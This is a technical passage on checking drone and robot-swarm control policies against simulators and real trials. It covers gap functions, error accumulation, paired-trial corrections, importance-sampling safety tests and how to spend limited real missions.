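1. Cover the permitted states with balls of radius r, and take the center of each ball as a sample.
2. From each center, run a simple model and a detailed simulator for one step under every permitted action. If the simulator is random, repeat its step many times and average the results.
3. Fit the lowest function that is at least as high as the observed difference at every center.
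4. Raise this function to cover the states between the centers.

The result is

γ(x, u) = fitted value + L·r + δ

Here L combines Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the model, the simulator and the fitted function change between nearby states. The allowance δ accounts for the error from averaging a limited number of random steps, and is zero for a deterministic simulator. Sangeerth and Jagtap also cover a continuous range of actions with balls, which adds a similar term.

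The guarantee requires a valid L and, for random simulators, a known limit on the variance. The researchers estimate both from data in their examples. For drones, L could be very large at the edge of another drone's downwash, where a small change in position causes a large change in force.

Despite their titles, these papers compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, not a real robot. In one example, a wheeled TurtleBot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with the earlier, deterministic gap function hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same start. The controller that accounted for randomness hit none. In the neural version's main example, a robot that can drive sideways hit an obstacle without the gap function and reached its target with it. Data collection and fitting took about a day and a half for this robot, which has only two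 state variables.

Sangeerth and colleagues state a 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot, but it concerns the average result of a step, and an average path can avoid an obstacle that individual runs hit. The proof also applies its probability bound to one state and action at a time, so it does not establish that the gap function is valid for all states and actions at once.

The bound is very loose. It allows a position error of about 0.11 m in each direction per step of 0.01 seconds, during which the robot can move only 0.01 m. If errors that large occurred at every step, the robot could not correct for them. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence that the controller works, but only from that one starting point.

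To use a one-step bound for a whole mission, engineers have to work out how the errors build up. Let e(t) be the distance between the simulated and real states after t steps, and let a be the largest factor by which one step can stretch an existing difference. If no step adds an error of more than γ, then

e(t+1) ≤ a·e(t) + γ

Starting from no error, this gives after T steps

e(T) ≤ γ·(a^T − 1)/(a − 1)

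For a = 1, the bound is T·γ. The table shows the bound for the crossing drones over 100 steps if each step adds at most 1 cm.

| How existing differences change | a | Largest error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 10% per step | 0.9 | 10 cm |
| Stay the same | 1 | 1 m |
| Grow by 10% per second | 1.059 | 52 m |

Engineers can allow for an error of 10 cm per drone by requiring 0.7 m between simulated drones instead of 0.5 m, but an error of 52 m makes the simulation useless as proof. A good one-step model therefore helps much more if the policy also corrects small deviations.

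Another obstacle is that the number of balls needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of drones. A gap function for a swarm would probably have to describe one effect at a time using a few variables, such as downwash as a function of two drones' relative position. *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems* (Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer, 2025) provides the kind of data this needs. It reports forces and torques measured on quadrotors flying close together, and uses images of moving particles to map the airflow beneath one drone and beneath an interacting pair.

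### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

Engineers can also correct the simulator's average result without modeling the cause of its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

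For each of n real missions, the team also simulates a mission with the same start and conditions. Write y for the real outcome and s for the simulated one. The average real outcome equals the average simulated outcome plus the average difference:

E[y] = E[s] + E[y − s]

The team estimates the first term from M additional simulated missions and the second from the n pairs:

estimate = (1/M)·Σ s_j + (1/n)·Σ (y_i − s_i)

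Suppose 95% of 10,000 simulated missions succeed. In 60 pairs of real and simulated missions, 51 real missions and 56 simulated ones succeed, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 5/60, or 8.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 95% gives a corrected success rate of 86.7%.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the real conditions are a random sample from those of interest. Its variance is

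Var(s)/M + Var(y − s)/n

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. An estimate from real trials alone would have a variance of Var(y)/n, so pairing real trials with simulated ones can help only if Var(y − s) is smaller than Var(y). If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, with 60 paired trials in each setting.

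| Policy and setting | Correlation | Saving in hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task, tested on many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

In the first setting, 700 additional simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. In the last setting, the simulator's results did not help predict which real trials would go well, so subtracting them only added noise. Teams should therefore measure the correlation between simulated and real results on a few paired trials before running a large simulation campaign.

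Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in the real and simulated trials of each pair, and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting conditions. Researchers testing drones cannot make the simulator reproduce every real gust, but they could average over many simulated gusts from each real trial's starting conditions.

Simulated and real results have to correlate across individual missions, but studies of simulator quality often compare policies. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) build a simulator from videos of real objects. Its success rates correlate strongly with real ones across several robot-arm policies and stages of training. Such a simulator can help a team choose the better policy, but it may not be able to predict which of that policy's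 missions will fail.

Simulations can help estimate real performance even when they are not paired with real missions. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict real outcomes from other data, including simulations, earlier policies and related robots. It averages the predictions over many new scenarios, then corrects that average with real trials held out from training. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, roughly the effect of 60% more real trials. A swarm team that often retrains its policy could train the predictor on old flights, because the predictor's errors do not bias the corrected estimate.

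None of these methods helps much with rare collisions. If no collision occurs in any of the 60 real missions or their paired simulations, every difference is zero and the estimate equals the simulated collision rate, which might be one in a million. But up to 4.9% of real missions could still end in a collision that the simulator fails to predict, so the upper bound stays near 5%. The correction is much more useful for outcomes that vary from mission to mission, such as the success rate of a difficult task or the average distance between drones.

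### Testing a new policy on an old policy's flights

An operator with a swarm already in service can also use real data from flights of the current policy, the baseline. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use this data to test a candidate policy before it flies. They train the candidate in a simulator, but the test uses only real data.

The test works because the physics is the same under both policies. The probability of a complete flight is a product of two kinds of factors: how likely the policy is to choose each action, and how likely the world is to respond as it does. The second kind cancels out when we compare the policies:

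w = product over all steps of (candidate's probability of the action / baseline's probability of the action)

Multiplying each baseline flight's cost by w gives an estimate of the candidate's average cost. This is importance sampling with the baseline as the proposal distribution. Tangri and Calliess weight the cost at each step by the ratios up to that step, which gives the same average with less noise.

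The formula doesn't involve a simulator, so a bad one cannot make the test invalid. But if the simulator is too optimistic, the candidate's real cost may be close to the limit or above it. A candidate close to the limit needs many more flights to pass, and an unsafe one passes with at most the small error probability that the test allows.

The test is also anytime-valid, so engineers can check the result after every flight, as with Wald's sequential test. It works like a series of bets. The engineers start with a capital of 1 and bet on each flight that the weighted cost will be below the limit. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/β. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that it ever passes is at most β.

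To cover an unlimited series of candidates, the method gives each test a smaller share of β than the last. The basic schedule is a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. If a candidate fails, the next one can reuse the same flights. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline and its share of β goes to the next test.

Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three simulated control tasks. Each task used one simulator for training and another, less favorable one to stand in for the real world. Across 20 training runs per task, the method stayed within its promised failure rate and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. They have not yet tested it on physical robots.

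The baseline has to meet several conditions:

- **Safety:** engineers must know that it is safe by construction, or verify it on its own real flights.
- **Randomness:** it must give some probability to every action that the candidate might take. A deterministic network does not qualify.
- **Similarity:** the weights must stay below a known maximum, which limits how different the candidate can be.

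These conditions are hard to meet at the same time for 20 drones. A baseline that sends the drones across one at a time would avoid collisions by design, but it would never take the actions of a policy that flies them all at once, so its flights could not be used to test that policy.

Importance weights also vary more in a swarm. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical weight is within a factor of 2.7 of the median for one drone's 100 decisions and within a factor of 87 for the swarm's 2,000 decisions.

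The method would also need a lot of data. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1, a clean mission has a loss of 0, the limit on the average loss is 0.001, and no weight exceeds 10. By the paper's formulas, one test at β = 0.05 then takes about 60,000 baseline missions, even if none has a collision. An operator flying 1,000 missions a day could collect these in two months. The method also assumes that missions are independent and conditions don't change, so a change of season during those months could invalidate the result.

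### What physical swarms have shown

The clearest comparison of simulated and physical swarms uses wheeled robots. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom 3.7 m square. The robots move at random under hand-written rules, not neural networks. They must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the surrounding amber buffer zone at a time.

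The researchers ran 200-second trials in a simple simulator, in a detailed physics simulator and on the physical robots. The table shows how long the robots spent in each zone. The times for the simple simulator come from a formal model built on that simulator's averaged data.

| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| A robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
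| More than one robot in the amber zone | – | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | – | 31 s | 80 s |

All three versions showed that the swarm breaks the fire-exit rule, so the simulators were good enough to reveal a design fault. They were much less accurate about its extent. The detailed simulator and the physical trials differed most, by a factor of four, on the time that more than one robot spent in the amber zone. Small errors in each robot's simulated motion could explain this if they also change how the robots meet. But with only five physical trials and no published spread, some of the difference may be due to chance. The tracking cameras also lost sight of the robots at times, once for 22.8 seconds.

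*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets the safety requirements for this swarm, including a limit of fewer than one high-impact collision per day of faultless operation. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, demonstrating this at β = 0.05 takes three days without a high-impact collision, or about 1,300 trials of 200 seconds. The five physical trials lasted less than 17 minutes in total.

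*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a system more like the crossing drones. Its neural-controlled quadrotors race through gates at up to 22 m/s. With four copies of the policy in the same race, the drones completed about 90% of the course on average in simulation and 90.9% in reality.

That agreement is encouraging, but the real figure comes from only three races, and at least two of the 12 drones did not finish. If only one of those races had a crash, the exact binomial upper bound on the share of races with a crash is 86%. In simulation, completion fell to 56% with eight drones, but nobody has checked this result with physical drones.

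The racing simulator includes downwash. It releases particles beneath each rotor and calculates their initial speed as

v = √( thrust / (2 × air density × rotor area) )

This is about 7 m/s for a hovering drone like those Geles and colleagues flew, which had a mass of 220 grams and 3-inch propellers. They describe the airflow model as very coarse but sufficient to capture the main effects. Race completion rates depend on many other things, so they can't be used to confirm this separately.

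Comparisons of single drones measure accuracy more directly. *Crazyflow* (2026) repeats real flights in simulation and reports smaller position errors than the other simulators it tests. It averages the error over the second of three laps to leave out the effects of starting and stopping. That is reasonable for comparing simulators, but a collision depends on the largest error, which may well occur during starting or stopping.

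Real robots may also have safety features that the simulator lacks. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a hardware protection layer made robots slow down or turn away before contacts that the simulator allowed. The robots gathered less closely than in simulation but did better on a task that required a controlled speed. An unmodeled feature can therefore make real robots safer and still invalidate the simulator's predictions.

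There is less physical evidence on lost messages. The payload-carrying drones received their observations from a central computer that imitated decentralized operation. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* covers losses of up to 50% of messages, but only in simulation. *EgoSwarm* (2026) reports that when 30% of messages are dropped and the rest are delayed by a further 100 milliseconds, its policy succeeds in 66.7% of trials on average, 5.5 percentage points less than with normal communication. The percentages suggest 30 trials for each of three tasks. If so, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

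*EgoSwarm* also drops each message independently, whereas real interference can block messages from many drones at once. With independent losses of 30%, the chance that ten messages in a row fail is about six in a million, but a jammer could cause this in every mission. Another option is to fly without messages. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five real drones sensed their surroundings with lasers and flew without collisions indoors and outdoors, including among dense vegetation. A simulator for such a swarm must model the laser sensors accurately but does not have to model radio links between drones.

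Physical tests also need measurements frequent enough to detect near misses. Checks made only at the crossing drones' decision steps would miss most head-on encounters, and the outdoor swarm in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) transmitted its flight data even less often, once per second.

### How to spend 60 real missions

A team with 60 real missions for its 20 drones can fly them all under ordinary conditions. If none has a collision, the bound is 4.9%. One collision raises it to 7.7%. If the team then changes the policy, it has to start the trials again. The team should spread the missions over different days so they are not all flown in the same wind.

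The team can learn more about a known weakness by staging it. Suppose one drone passes over another in 3% of ordinary missions. Sixty ordinary missions would contain about two such passes on average, with a 16% chance of containing none. The team could instead arrange a pass in every mission, at realistic heights and speeds. If 60 of these missions produce no collisions, the upper bound on the probability of a collision given a pass is 6%, with β = 0.025. Passes then contribute at most 0.03 × 0.06, or 0.18%, to the overall collision probability.

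This overall figure assumes that passes occur in no more than 3% of missions and that the simulator is right about all the others. If 3.7 million simulated missions without passes are also free of collisions, they add one in a million to the bound, using the remaining β of 0.025. Reaching the same 0.18% with ordinary real missions alone would take about 1,660 of them.

The table compares ways to use the 60 missions, assuming no real or simulated mission has a collision. The total β is 0.05 in every row.

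| Use of the real missions | Assumption about the simulator | Bound on real collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missions | none | 4.9% |
| Ordinary missions, plus millions of simulated ones | none | 4.9% |
| Staged passes, plus 3.7 million simulated missions | correct when no drone passes over another, and passes occur in at most 3% of missions | 0.18% |
| Checking a known physical limit on position error, plus 3 million simulated missions with a wider collision distance | no real drone ever strays beyond the limit | 0.0001% |

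The last bound is by far the lowest, but 60 missions cannot establish its assumption. Even if every drone stays within the limit in all 60, up to 4.9% of new missions could exceed it. To justify the assumption, the team would need a physical reason, such as a barrier or an independent system that stops any drone that strays too far.

Staging is usually the better choice when engineers know which conditions worry them, since it replaces the simulator where they trust it least. They should still fly some ordinary missions, because staged tests will not reveal a problem that nobody thought of. With 40 staged missions and 20 ordinary ones, the staged missions bound the collision probability during a pass at 8.8% for β = 0.025. The ordinary ones bound the probability of any collision at 17% for the same β, which is weak but does not depend on the simulator.
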